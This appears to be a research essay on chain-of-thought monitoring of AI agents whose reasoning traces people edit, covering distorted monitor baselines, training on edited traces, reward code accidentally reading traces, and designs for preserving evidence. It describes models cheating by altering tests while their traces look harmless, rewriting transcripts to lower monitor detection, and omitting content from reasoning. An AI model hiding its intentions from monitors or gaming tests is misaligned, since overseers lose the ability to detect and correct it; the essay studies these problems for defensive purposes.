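The total number of flags rises by only 12, because 28 true flags disappear and 40 false ones are added. The total typically varies about that much by chance from month to month, so someone watching it would see nothing unusual. But reviewers now have to read about 13 flagged traces to find one problem, up from three or four. The combined score for sensitivity and specificity doesn't reveal the change either, because it stays at about 0.79.

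If the team does look into the flags, it will find that true ones have fallen by 70%. But the agent began 50 problematic traces in both months, and its tendencies are the same. The fall measures how many problems the editors caught, so the team can use it to judge the editors but not to conclude that the agent has improved.

An edit can also lower a monitor's score substantially while the problem remains. Anthropic had Claude Mythos Preview rewrite transcripts of cheating to make them harder for the monitor used during its training to detect. A single attempt lowered detection rates by between 1% and 60%, according to Anthropic's April 2026 risk report, though the monitor still caught every one of these cheats often enough to count as a severe issue. The effect would presumably be smaller when someone tidies the billing agent's prose, because they aren't trying to mislead a monitor.

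### Model text that follows human text

Excluding the person's words from the score doesn't remove their influence, because the model wrote its later steps in response to them. For instance, after von Recum and colleagues edited models' reasoning traces, the models wrote sentences expressing doubt. A monitor that treats doubt as a sign of trouble would give those sentences higher scores.

Edits near the start of a trace may have the widest effect. Van Deventer and colleagues found that Qwen3-32B gave "Okay" a 99.89% probability of opening its trace, and OLMo-3.1-32B gave it 99.52%. They asked models to follow simple rules in their traces, such as numbering every sentence, and the models mostly failed. When the researchers supplied a first token that fitted the rule, the models followed the rule much more often. The effect was strongest for rules about adding something or changing the style,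 and weaker for rules about leaving out a word.

The experiment measured whether the models followed rules, so it doesn't show how a monitor's scores would change. But if one token can alter the format of everything after it, a person's opening sentence could plausibly produce a trace unlike any in the reference set, even though an edit log would correctly attribute nearly all the steps to the model.

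### Edited traces in the reference set

Teams have to update their reference traces when the model or the tasks change. Suppose this team uses the month with 2,000 edited traces as its new reference set. The false-alarm rate across all harmless traces is now 1.4%, so the team raises the threshold to bring it back to 1%.

The size of the damage depends on how the scores are distributed. If the scores for harmless unedited, harmless edited and problematic traces follow bell curves of equal width, the new threshold lowers the monitor's sensitivity from 80% to about 76%. If people edited half of all traces and the rest of the example stayed the same, sensitivity would fall to about 71%. These losses are moderate, but they affect unedited traces, which may not have had a human reader. Edits that make traces look unusually clean would instead lower the threshold, and the monitor would raise more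 false alarms on ordinary traces.

A mismatch between scores and labels could do more harm. Suppose the monitor reads each trace as the model first wrote it, but the team labels it by the final result. The 35 traces that people corrected then count as harmless because the agent ended up repairing the function, even though the text the monitor scored still contains the original proposals to cheat. The monitor would flag about 28 of them, and these correct detections would make up more than a quarter of the roughly 100 false alarms the team allows. The team would then raise the threshold to offset them. To prevent this, the team has to score and label the same version of each trace.

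### Edited traces as training data

If the developer trains the next version of the model on the edited traces, the model changes along with the baseline, and the team can no longer use one to check the other.

Baker and colleagues showed in 2025 that training can make a model's traces misleading. They trained a model on programming tasks where it could cheat by changing the tests. They counted a solution as cheating if it passed the tests as the model had left them but failed once the researchers restored the originals, so the count didn't depend on the trace. With ordinary training, the model cheated more and more, and openly described the cheating in its traces. The researchers then made the monitor's verdict on the trace part of the reward. A little of this training produced a more capable model that cheated no more than before. With more of it, the traces came to look harmless while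 the model kept cheating at a significant rate.

A model trained on people's corrections learns to imitate an approved text instead of avoiding a penalty. The effect depends largely on whether the correction also changed what the agent did. In the billing trace, the person stepped in before the agent acted, and the agent then repaired the function. Imitating that example teaches the agent to propose the repair and carry it out. If someone had edited the trace after the agent added the special case, the example would pair an innocent-looking trace with a cheat. Developers who train on edited traces therefore need to know when each edit was made and to check the code as well as the text.

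Training software also needs a record of which words the model should imitate. Normally, it can give the human steps a weight of zero, so the model learns to respond to them without learning to write them. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, quotes Anthropic's account of a mistake in this weighting. The company had placed misbehaviour in the model's earlier turns to teach it to report what had gone wrong. A bug gave those turns full weight, so the model was also learning to misbehave. At that stage, it was about twice as likely to go along with harmful prefilled turns as Claude Mythos Preview had been at a comparable point. Anthropic fixed the bug and restarted training from before the error for the models that became Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

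### What developers disclosed in 2026

Traces can also affect training when nobody intends it. In its April report, Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had let the code that calculates rewards read the traces in about 8% of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes. The error was confined to tasks that involved operating graphical interfaces, office work and a small set of science and engineering tasks. It also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic said it didn't know how much the error had changed the models' reasoning.

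By August, Anthropic had found more leaks, and it acknowledged that it had previously believed almost all the leaks were gone. According to the passages that thezvi quotes, it estimated the share of leaked episodes used in training at 5.1% for Mythos Preview, 2.7% for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and between 0.2% and 1.4% for three versions of Opus.

OpenAI made a similar mistake. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* explains that grader models saw the reasoning traces in some of OpenAI's training episodes, including 1.5% of those for GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI's overall monitorability score stayed fairly constant during the affected training. The reviewer thought OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the concern, but gave an example of damage that the score would miss. Suppose the model mentioned wanting power in 0.1% of the affected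 episodes, or about 15 in every million overall, and the grader penalised the model only in those episodes. The model could learn to stop mentioning this without changing the rest of its traces, so the score would stay the same. The reviewer put the chance that training had suppressed something like this at perhaps 3%.

As with the 10,000 billing traces, an average can look normal even after the few traces that mattered have changed. Later models could also inherit the damage, because developers train them partly on earlier models' output.

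Frequent leaks are easy to find. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* suggests reading exactly what the reward code received in 100 random episodes. If 8% of episodes have a leak, the sample will almost certainly contain one. If only one in 10,000 does, the chance is about 1%. For rare leaks, Redwood proposes an automated check that changes only the trace and tests whether the reward changes. A team that thinks its edited traces play no part in training could use the same check.

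### Correction without training

A correction that nobody trains on doesn't change the model's weights. The billing agent begins its next task with the same tendencies, so the correction doesn't apply the pressure that Baker and colleagues studied. The agent may still respond to it within the same trace, and an agent with a memory of past edits may carry that response into other tasks.

Keeping this separation is hard because people learn from corrections and then change the model. Baker and colleagues raised this issue about their own monitor. When it revealed a way to cheat, they repaired the training tasks, but repairing only what the monitor detects could gradually favour cheats it can't detect. They had no evidence that this had happened.

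Choosing between models can also indirectly favor traces that reveal less. Suppose two versions of the agent cheat equally often, but the first writes down its plan to cheat nine times out of ten and the second only half the time. People will correct the first version more often, so a team that releases the version needing fewer corrections will pick the second. This pressure is far weaker than a penalty applied over millions of episodes, because a team makes only a few such choices, but it could add up over several generations of models.

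Anthropic tries to limit such effects by treating its monitoring as a held-out test. It doesn't train directly against its monitors or use them to revise its remedies. When monitoring reveals a problem, the company builds a simple separate test that reproduces it, develops a remedy using that test, and takes the training data from a third source. A team could treat human corrections similarly, investigating when someone edits a trace but not using the edited text or the number of edits as a training target.

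### How far models can shape their traces

Training pressure is more dangerous if models are good at controlling what they write in their traces. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* measured this by giving 13 models rules for their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words or writing only in lower case. The models followed the rules in 0.1% to 15.4% of traces. They did slightly better when told someone was monitoring them. Larger models had more control, but one small model's score fell more than tenfold during reinforcement learning.

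These scores are a poor guide to the newest models, which AISI's more recent tests found to be better at leaving out specified content. Van Deventer and colleagues also question what the scores measure. A model that has to write in capitals fails as soon as it begins with its habitual "Okay", but it can leave something important out of a later step without changing how it begins. Low scores may therefore understate how much control a model has later in its trace.

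In their comparison of 12 models, those better at adding material or changing style had more monitorable traces on the physics test (correlations from 0.29 to 0.74). Those better at leaving out a word or avoiding the first person had less monitorable traces (correlations of −0.55 and −0.37). The pattern was weaker or absent in other tests, and 12 models are too few to establish it. Still, the ability to leave things out most directly affects a baseline built from warning signs, so a developer should report it separately from the average.

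Van Deventer and colleagues also cite METR's finding that small amounts of fine-tuning can increase control. A developer who trains on edited traces should therefore measure control again afterwards, even if the edits had nothing to do with monitoring.

### When the monitor is the author

To save money, a team may ask the billing agent to check its own work. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) tested how this affects the verdict. Models rated the same action either in the conversation where they had produced it or in a new one, where it appeared in the user's message.

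Models were often more lenient in the second case. In one test, they wrote fixes for real software problems and rated whether each would work. Khullar and colleagues found that a working fix got a higher rating than a failing one with probability 0.99 when the model rated the fixes in a new conversation, 0.92 when it rated each fix in the turn after writing it, and 0.89 when it wrote and rated the fix in the same response. The leniency raised the ratings of bad fixes most. In another test, the leniency made models five times as likely to approve code that followed malicious instructions planted in the files. More reasoning didn't consistently reduce the leniency.

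Telling a model that it had written the code usually changed the average rating by no more than half a point on a ten-point scale. Ratings changed more when the code appeared in the model's own turn, and the effect was usually strongest when the model had written it.

A baseline can be misleading before anyone edits a trace, because teams often test monitors on a fixed set of examples that other models or people wrote. In the programming test, the self-monitoring format scored 0.99 on such examples, so a developer who used them to set a threshold would expect the monitor to perform far better than it does in use.

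Edited traces mix the agent's steps with a person's. If the agent is lenient only towards its own steps, it will judge the person's more strictly, and edited traces will look riskier than unedited ones. If it can't tell them apart, it may be lenient towards both. Khullar and colleagues rated whole actions, so their results don't show which would happen within a trace. A separate monitor that reads the trace in a new conversation avoids the problem they found.

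### Repairing the baseline

The most effective remedy is for the monitor to score each step before anyone can edit it. In the example, the monitor would read all 50 problems as the agent first wrote them, and the team would again get about 140 flags, 40 of them true. The software has to save this score with the original text. If the monitor also scores the finished trace, that score should have its own baseline.

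Scoring a trace early can't recover the steps an agent didn't write because it was interrupted. The team should therefore compare interrupted traces with reference traces cut off at the same point. Unedited control runs could supply the missing steps.

If the original text is gone, the team can at least keep separate baselines for edited and unedited traces. Setting a threshold on harmless edited traces would lower the false-alarm rate for edited traces from 3% to 1%, and the edits would no longer distort the threshold for unedited ones. But separate baselines require more data. The margin of error on a 1% false-alarm rate is about 0.2 percentage points with 10,000 harmless traces and more than 0.4 points with 2,000.

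The unedited traces also don't show what the agent is like when left alone. In the example, 15 of the 8,000 unedited traces (0.19%) are problematic, compared with 0.5% of traces before people began to edit. The monitor flags 1.15% of the unedited traces, down from 1.4%. The agent appears to have improved because people were more likely to edit the bad traces, which left fewer of them in the unedited set.

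The team can also score only the steps the model wrote, so that the monitor doesn't flag the agent for the person's words or count them in its favour. The monitor should still receive the human steps as labelled context, because "I'll do that now" is unclear without the sentence before it. The model's steps after an edit then need a separate baseline of steps that also follow an edit. For the billing agent, the monitor would score steps 1 and 2 against ordinary traces and the repair in step 3 against other steps that agents wrote after someone had told them what to do.

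## Whether one trace can be both edited and observed

Comparing step 3 with other steps that follow an edit makes sense only if those steps still count as observations of the model. A short argument says that they don't:

1. To observe a model is to read content that depends on the model alone.
2. An edit fixes some of the content from outside.
3. The model computes every later step from text that includes the edit.
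4. So nothing after the first edit is an observation of the model.

If this is right, a team has to decide for each trace whether to correct it or learn from it. The person who replaced the billing agent's step 2 would have made the rest of the trace unusable as evidence.

### Where the argument goes wrong

The first premise is too strong, because no trace depends on the model alone. A user wrote the question, a developer wrote the system prompt, and much of a coding agent's context consists of files and test results. Overseers still treat what the model writes next as an observation. Experimenters even change the input on purpose, as when Lanham and colleagues put a mistake into a trace and learned about the model from whether its answer changed. Likewise, a doctor who taps a patient's knee observes a reflex, although the tap came from the doctor. In both cases the observer knows what came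 from outside, and the first premise should have required that instead. An edit meets this condition if it is logged, but not if it is silent.

The second premise holds for typed sentences, but only partly for choosing among continuations, where the person selects from text the model wrote.

The third premise is correct about the calculation, but it doesn't establish how much the edit matters later. The extra doubt that von Recum and colleagues saw after an edit disappeared within about five sentences. But other outside influences build up. When Macar and colleagues pasted longer and longer parts of hint-influenced traces into questions without the hint, the share of hinted answers usually rose gradually, and no single sentence was responsible. The word "Wait" was also 30% rarer in traces written with a hint. A reader therefore can't assume that an edit has stopped mattering just because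 the text no longer mentions it.

After the first edit, the trace shows what the model does given that edit, not what it would have done undisturbed. We can call this conditional observation.

### Conditional observation

In the billing trace, the observations from step 3 onwards are conditional on the person's sentence, as in the likelihood calculation for a trace with two authors.

Conditional observation requires a log of each edit's exact text and position, so that a reader knows what the agent was responding to in later steps. It also requires a copy of the branch from before the edit, which preserves the agent's own proposal.

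Each further edit makes the condition under which the agent's later steps were observed more specific. The team can generate other runs in which the same sentence follows step 1 if that is the only edit. After ten edits, the agent writes its last steps in response to a sequence that has probably never occurred before, so even a perfectly logged trace may help little in predicting what the agent will do elsewhere.

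An edit can also produce evidence sooner. A tester could insert "I could just special-case this invoice" into a copy of the trace and see whether the agent objects. It might take hundreds of runs for an agent to have that idea unprompted.

### People who think aloud

A harder objection is that an agent that expects people to rewrite its steps may write with those people in mind from step 1, before any edit. That expectation could come from the system prompt, training, a memory of earlier sessions or a labelled edit earlier in the trace. Without any of these, the model computes step 1 exactly as it would in a run that nobody will edit.

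Reactivity is a change in people's behaviour caused by being measured or watched. Psychologists have studied it in people who say their thoughts aloud while solving problems. In *Verbal Reports as Data*, Ericsson and Simon (1980) distinguished three levels of thinking aloud. At the first, people speak thoughts that are already in words. At the second, they put other thoughts into words, such as images. At the third, they have to select, infer or explain, for instance because an experimenter wants a reason for every move. Ericsson and Simon predicted that the first two levels would leave the course of thinking unchanged, though the second might slow it. The third would change it, because people would have to attend to things they would otherwise ignore.

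Most of the studies they reviewed fit this prediction. In one, 40 people thought aloud while learning to tell pairs of letters apart, and 20 worked in silence. The groups did not differ reliably in how many problems they solved, but those who spoke took about 50% longer. Other researchers used the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which players move a stack of disks between pegs. Participants who had to give a reason for each move needed fewer moves and kept this advantage on a harder version afterwards. A follow-up found the same improvement in people who gave their reasons silently, so speaking aloud wasn't the cause.

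Fox, Ericsson and Best later pooled 94 studies with nearly 3,500 participants in *Do procedures for verbal reporting of thinking have to be reactive?* (2011). They measured effects as correlations, where zero means no effect. The correlation for plain thinking aloud was −0.03, which they could not distinguish from zero. Describing or explaining one's thoughts improved performance, and all the procedures tended to add time. Double and Birney (2019), in *Reactivity to Measures of Metacognition*, mention one exception, a study in which thinking aloud raised older adults' scores on a test of abstract reasoning by an average of 11 IQ points. It did not raise younger adults' scores, and it had no effect on three other tasks.

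If models resemble people in this respect, software that prompts the agent to justify each step to its user will disturb the trace more than software that only displays the steps. But the human studies are a loose guide to models. Silence is a fair control for people because they still think when silent, whereas a model without a trace loses its scratchpad. For a model, the right comparison is between traces written with and without notice that someone will read them. The human studies also measured performance, which doesn't show whether people withheld embarrassing thoughts from a listener, since they could do so and still solve a puzzle equally well.

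### Telling a model that someone is reading

Mehta (2026), in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, made this comparison with 11 models. The models answered multiple-choice questions that contained a hint pointing to a wrong answer, and Mehta counted how often their written reasoning mentioned the hint. The models mentioned it in 20.7% of cases normally and in 21.8% when the prompt added that their reasoning was being monitored and logged, a difference that could be due to chance. Stronger wordings added at most 6.3 percentage points. When another prompt told the models to check for hints and state what they found, mentions rose to 100%. However, the models also appeared to report hints in 68.2% of questions that had none, and their accuracy fell by 15.9 points.

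As with people, telling models about a reader had little effect and requiring them to report had a large one, though here the requirement made performance worse. The measurement was crude, however, because Mehta detected mentions by searching for words such as "hint" and "metadata". A reply stating that the question contained no hints would apparently have counted as reporting one, which could explain much of the 68.2%. The averages also combine opposite effects, since notice of monitoring raised Claude Opus 4's rate from 7% to 15% and lowered GPT-5.2's from 2% to 0.5%. Finally, a model has no obvious reason to hide an exam hint, but an agent that expects people to delete its plans to cheat may have a reason to hide them.

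A warning can also change a model's trace without changing its output. In Ou's experiments with planted poem topics, warned models often discussed the conflict between the two topics in their traces but still wrote about the planted one. Unwarned models did not discuss the conflict. Someone reading only the trace would have seen more care in the warned models and might have expected a better result.

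No model in these tests was told that people would rewrite its steps. The effect could be larger in models with more control over their traces. *Controllable Chains of Thought Can Reveal Less, Even Without Evasion Training* (2026) reports that one such model revealed less even when it wasn't told to hide anything.

A team can treat an agent's expectation of edits as one more condition of the observation and study how the agent writes for readers who may intervene. The resulting traces are the right evidence if the agent will always work under such readers, but they are doubtful evidence about a copy that will run unattended.

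### Saving each step and continuing the old branch

The easiest way to both edit and observe a trace is to save and score each step before anyone can change it, which is also the main remedy for a distorted baseline. This requires some storage and a short pause. The saved steps show what the agent proposed, but not what it would have done next if a step had not been edited.

To find out, the software can let the original branch continue. It copies the code as it stood at step 2, runs the original trace in that copy, and gives the person the other branch to edit. This takes a second run and an isolated set of files. Some actions can't be copied. If the agent's next move is to email a customer, the software has to simulate the customer, and the agent may behave differently in a simulation.

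A single continuation is also only one sample of what the model might write. Macar and colleagues sampled 100 continuations for every sentence they studied, and at that rate a 50-step trace would need 5,000. A team could limit this sampling to steps that a monitor has flagged.

*Learning to Be Monitored* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that separate sets of runs with and without an intervention show how often an outcome occurs in each set, but not which individual outcomes the intervention caused, however many branches are run. Reusing the same random seed doesn't by itself solve this. The earlier estimate that the person's sentence caused 42% of the repairs that followed it assumed that the sentence never prevented a repair. Without that assumption, the same counts (47 repairs in 100 runs without the sentence, 81 in 100 with it) are compatible with any figure from 42% to 65%.

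### Unedited runs and neutral edits

Branches show what might have happened in one trace. To learn how the agent behaves in general, the team can leave a random share of runs unedited. The software has to choose these runs before they start, so that a bad trace is as likely to be left unedited as a good one.

Suppose the team leaves one run in ten unedited. That is 1,000 of its 10,000 runs a month, and if 0.5% are problematic, about five will have problems. In the earlier example people corrected 70% of problems, so the team misses three or four corrections. It can avoid most of the harm by having someone check the code after the trace finishes and before release. But five cases give only a rough estimate of the true rate, which could be anywhere from about 0.2% to 1.2%. The unedited runs also don't show what would have happened in a particular edited run without the edits.

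If the agent is told about edits in every run, the reserved runs also don't remove the effect of expecting them. Giving the notice in only half of the reserved runs would measure the notice's effect, but not the effect of expectations the model acquired in training.

Comparing edited and unedited runs mixes the effect of what the editor wrote with the effect of being edited at all. Neutral edits can separate the two, as a placebo does in a drug trial. For example, in a random sample of runs, the editor changes "I'll look at the rounding function" to "Let me look at the rounding function". If the agent then behaves as it does in unedited runs, being edited probably makes little difference in itself. When the software labels edits, the editor can even put back the same words, so that only the label changes. This test requires a label, because without one the model's input would be unchanged.

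Neutral edits need extra runs and someone to check that the meaning hasn't shifted. They are also neutral only if the model doesn't react to them as tampering. The open models in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* could seldom locate a paraphrased step, even when told there was one. The researchers expect closed models to be the best at detecting changes, but couldn't test them because outsiders can't prefill them. A team using a closed model would have to repeat the detection test on it.

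### A trace to read beside a plan to edit

Another design uses one text for observation and another for editing. The agent reasons in a trace that nobody can change, then writes a plan. The person edits the plan, the software returns it to the agent as a user message with the changes marked, and the agent continues reasoning. In the billing case, the proposal to special-case the test stays in the trace, and the person replaces the corresponding line of the plan.

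This makes it easy to tell who wrote what, but the agent can still see its rejected proposal. *Co-FactChecker* argued for editing on the grounds that a mistake left in view can keep doing harm. The agent's later reasoning also responds to the edited plan, so it is still a conditional observation.

A person who reads only the plan may miss something that appears in the trace. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* examined cases in which a misleading hint had influenced an open-weight model. In 55.4% of the cases where the trace acknowledged the hint, the answer left it out, and for two models the share was above 90%. The hint appeared only in the answer in 0.5% of cases. A plan differs from a quiz answer, but it is also written for the user and could omit the same sort of thing. The paper suggests flagging any difference between the two texts. If the billing agent's trace discusses an invoice number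 that its plan never mentions, someone should look at the code that handles that invoice. If the provider hides the trace from users, only the provider can make this comparison.

### Choosing from 16 continuations

People can also steer by choosing among the model's proposals instead of typing. Suppose the software has the model write 16 versions of step 2, and the person picks one. Unlike a typed sentence, this choice conveys at most log₂ 16 = 4 bits, the information in the answers to four yes-or-no questions, and it can make a proposal at most 16 times as likely as it was under the model alone. A proposal that the model makes once in a thousand attempts would therefore reach the trace at most 1.6% of the time.

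The limit hardly restricts the person in the billing case. If the agent proposes the repair 22% of the time, as in the earlier example, at least one of 16 versions will contain it about 98% of the time. But the person could not tell the agent that the release is this afternoon unless the agent happened to guess it.

The 16 versions are also an observation of the agent. If five of them propose the special case, the team learns, while correcting the trace, that the agent probably makes that proposal between 11% and 59% of the time at this point. This works only if the software keeps the 15 rejected versions. It also requires generating 16 times as much text for that step and taking the time to read or rank it. The limit becomes weak over a long trace, because ten choices can convey 40 bits, enough to make a particular sequence about a trillion times as likely.

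### Training a model to credit an intervention

The designs so far keep records outside the model. Fu and colleagues trained models to report in their reasoning what role an added piece of information had played. They built 3,810 pairs of prompts, each consisting of a task with and without an added passage. The passage could be a missing piece of evidence, such as a clinical finding, or a tentative answer for the model to check. It could also ask for a deliberately wrong answer or give the model an incentive to lie. They then trained three open models separately by each of three methods:

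- In supervised fine-tuning, a frozen copy of the model received private instructions to explain how it had used or rejected the passage. The model being trained learned to imitate the copy's screened responses without seeing those instructions.
- In reinforcement learning, one judge read only the reasoning and decided whether it credited the passage and committed to the target outcome. Another read only the answer and decided whether that outcome had occurred. The model earned 4 points if both said yes, lost 2 if they disagreed, and got nothing if both said no.
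- In self-distillation, the model wrote its own responses. The frozen copy, again with private instructions, worked out how probable each token should have been, and training moved the model's probabilities for its reasoning towards those.

Fu and colleagues tested the results on 12 tasks with three monitors. They could not tell which outcomes the passage had caused, for the reason that applies to unpaired branches, so they calculated bounds. Let p₀ and p₁ be the rates of the target outcome without and with the passage, and let R = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁. If the monitor detects the passage's influence in a share d of the runs with that outcome, its detection rate r for outcomes the passage really caused satisfies

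max(0, (d + R − 1) / R) ≤ r ≤ min(1, d / R)

For the billing agent, with repair rates of 47% and 81%, R is 0.42. Let d be the share of runs ending in a repair in which a monitor finds the person's sentence credited. If d is 60%, the monitor's detection rate for repairs the sentence caused could be anywhere from 5% to 100%. If d is 90%, the range narrows to between 76% and 100%. If the agent never made the repair without the sentence, the detection rate would equal d.

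The table shows the scores with one monitor, GPT-OSS-120B. Each score is a bound on the detection rate multiplied by the share of runs without the target outcome that the monitor did not flag. The first figure in each cell uses the upper bound and the second uses the lower.

| Model | Before training | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning | Self-distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 76 / 69 | 83 / 78 | 84 / 83 | 82 / 73 |
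| Qwen3.5-9B | 74 / 68 | 75 / 72 | 74 / 68 | 74 / 70 |
| Mistral Small 3.2-24B | 46 / 37 | 65 / 51 | 76 / 62 | 57 / 46 |

The upper score rose in all 27 comparisons across models, methods and monitors, and the lower score rose in 26. Gains in the upper score ranged from 0.01 to 30.5 points. Results on single tasks varied more. After supervised fine-tuning, Qwen3.5-9B gained 48 points on deception with one monitor, but lost 31 points with another monitor on a task with added evidence.

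In one example, the prompt asked how to advertise a privacy app that secretly collects data, and added that fewer downloads would hurt the model's promotion. Before training, Qwen3.5-9B wrote in its reasoning that it had to refuse to deceive, then advertised the app's privacy anyway. After training with any of the methods, it still advertised the app's privacy, but its reasoning tied that choice to the added pressure. All three monitors then detected the pressure's influence every time, whereas before training they had detected it once in 12 attempts.

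The reinforcement-learning reward could encourage models to credit suggestions they didn't use. The tentative answers in the training data were always correct, so a model could reach the same answer by itself. If it then truthfully gave the suggestion no credit, it lost 2 points, but if it claimed to have relied on the suggestion, it gained 4. In the deception tasks, a model earned 4 points for lying and admitting it in its reasoning, and nothing for being honest. The evaluation wouldn't expose this false credit, because it counts false alarms only in runs where the target outcome did not occur. Some of the gain from reinforcement learning may therefore come from models crediting passages they didn't need. This risk is lower for the other two methods, because their instructions allowed for independent agreement.

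Fu and colleagues also did not test edited traces or models told to conceal an influence. They put the passages in the prompt, switched off the Qwen models' native thinking mode and had the models reason in a visible block. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026), a training study, found improvements even in models whose monitorability had already degraded, but it does not establish how well those improvements survive further training and attempts at evasion.

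Such training can't help with a silent edit, because the model has no sign of who typed the sentence. With a labelled edit, the log already shows who typed the words, and a trained agent could add whether it relied on them. For example, it could write that it is repairing the function because the user replaced its proposal, or that the code had already shown the repair was needed. The team could compare many such statements with the rates from resampling. If the agent attributes nearly every repair to the user's edit but makes half of them without one, it is overstating the edit's influence.

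### When the correction matters more

Someone responsible for the billing system may object that customers are about to receive wrong bills, and that the person who can prevent this should do so at once, whatever the effect on the evidence.

That is right about the order of events, but correcting a trace seldom conflicts with observing it. Saving step 2 takes a moment and doesn't delay the correction. The two conflict when the team deliberately leaves a problem uncorrected, in a reserved run or in an old branch that can affect the outside world. If the harm would be serious or hard to undo, the team should correct first and accept the gap in the record. Letting the trace finish does little harm when someone can still fix the code before release.

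The evidence can also prevent harm. Suppose the team wants to let the agent handle 100,000 tasks unattended. At a problem rate of 0.5%, about 500 problems would go uncorrected. It is then worth forgoing three or four corrections a month to estimate that rate, provided the team would act on the result.

In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak and colleagues make the general case for protecting this kind of evidence. They argue that traces are informative because models need to write things down to solve hard tasks, and tend to do so even when they don't need to. Training that rewards only the final answer puts little direct pressure on the trace, so the trace can contain intentions that the model has learned to keep out of its answers. They recommend that developers publish monitorability scores and weigh them when deciding what to train and release, and suggest going back to an earlier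 version of a model if its traces become less informative during training. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) adds badly specified rewards to a list of threats that includes pressure from monitors, traces leaking into grading, and reasoning that never becomes text.

Korbak and colleagues write that developers might reasonably accept a small loss of monitorability if supervising a model's reasoning made the model much better aligned. They find it plausible, though far from clear, that some interventions of this kind would work that well. Their trade-off concerns training, which changes every later trace. A correction within one run leaves the model's weights unchanged, so the case for allowing it is stronger, as long as developers don't train on the edited text.

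They also decline to recommend for or against showing traces to users. Users who see traces could report problems, but developers might feel pressure to make the traces look safe. Editing tools increase that pressure, because people who have to correct a trace will complain about steps that look bad. A company that responded by training the billing agent to write more presentable steps would get fewer complaints and edits, but its code might still contain just as many special cases.
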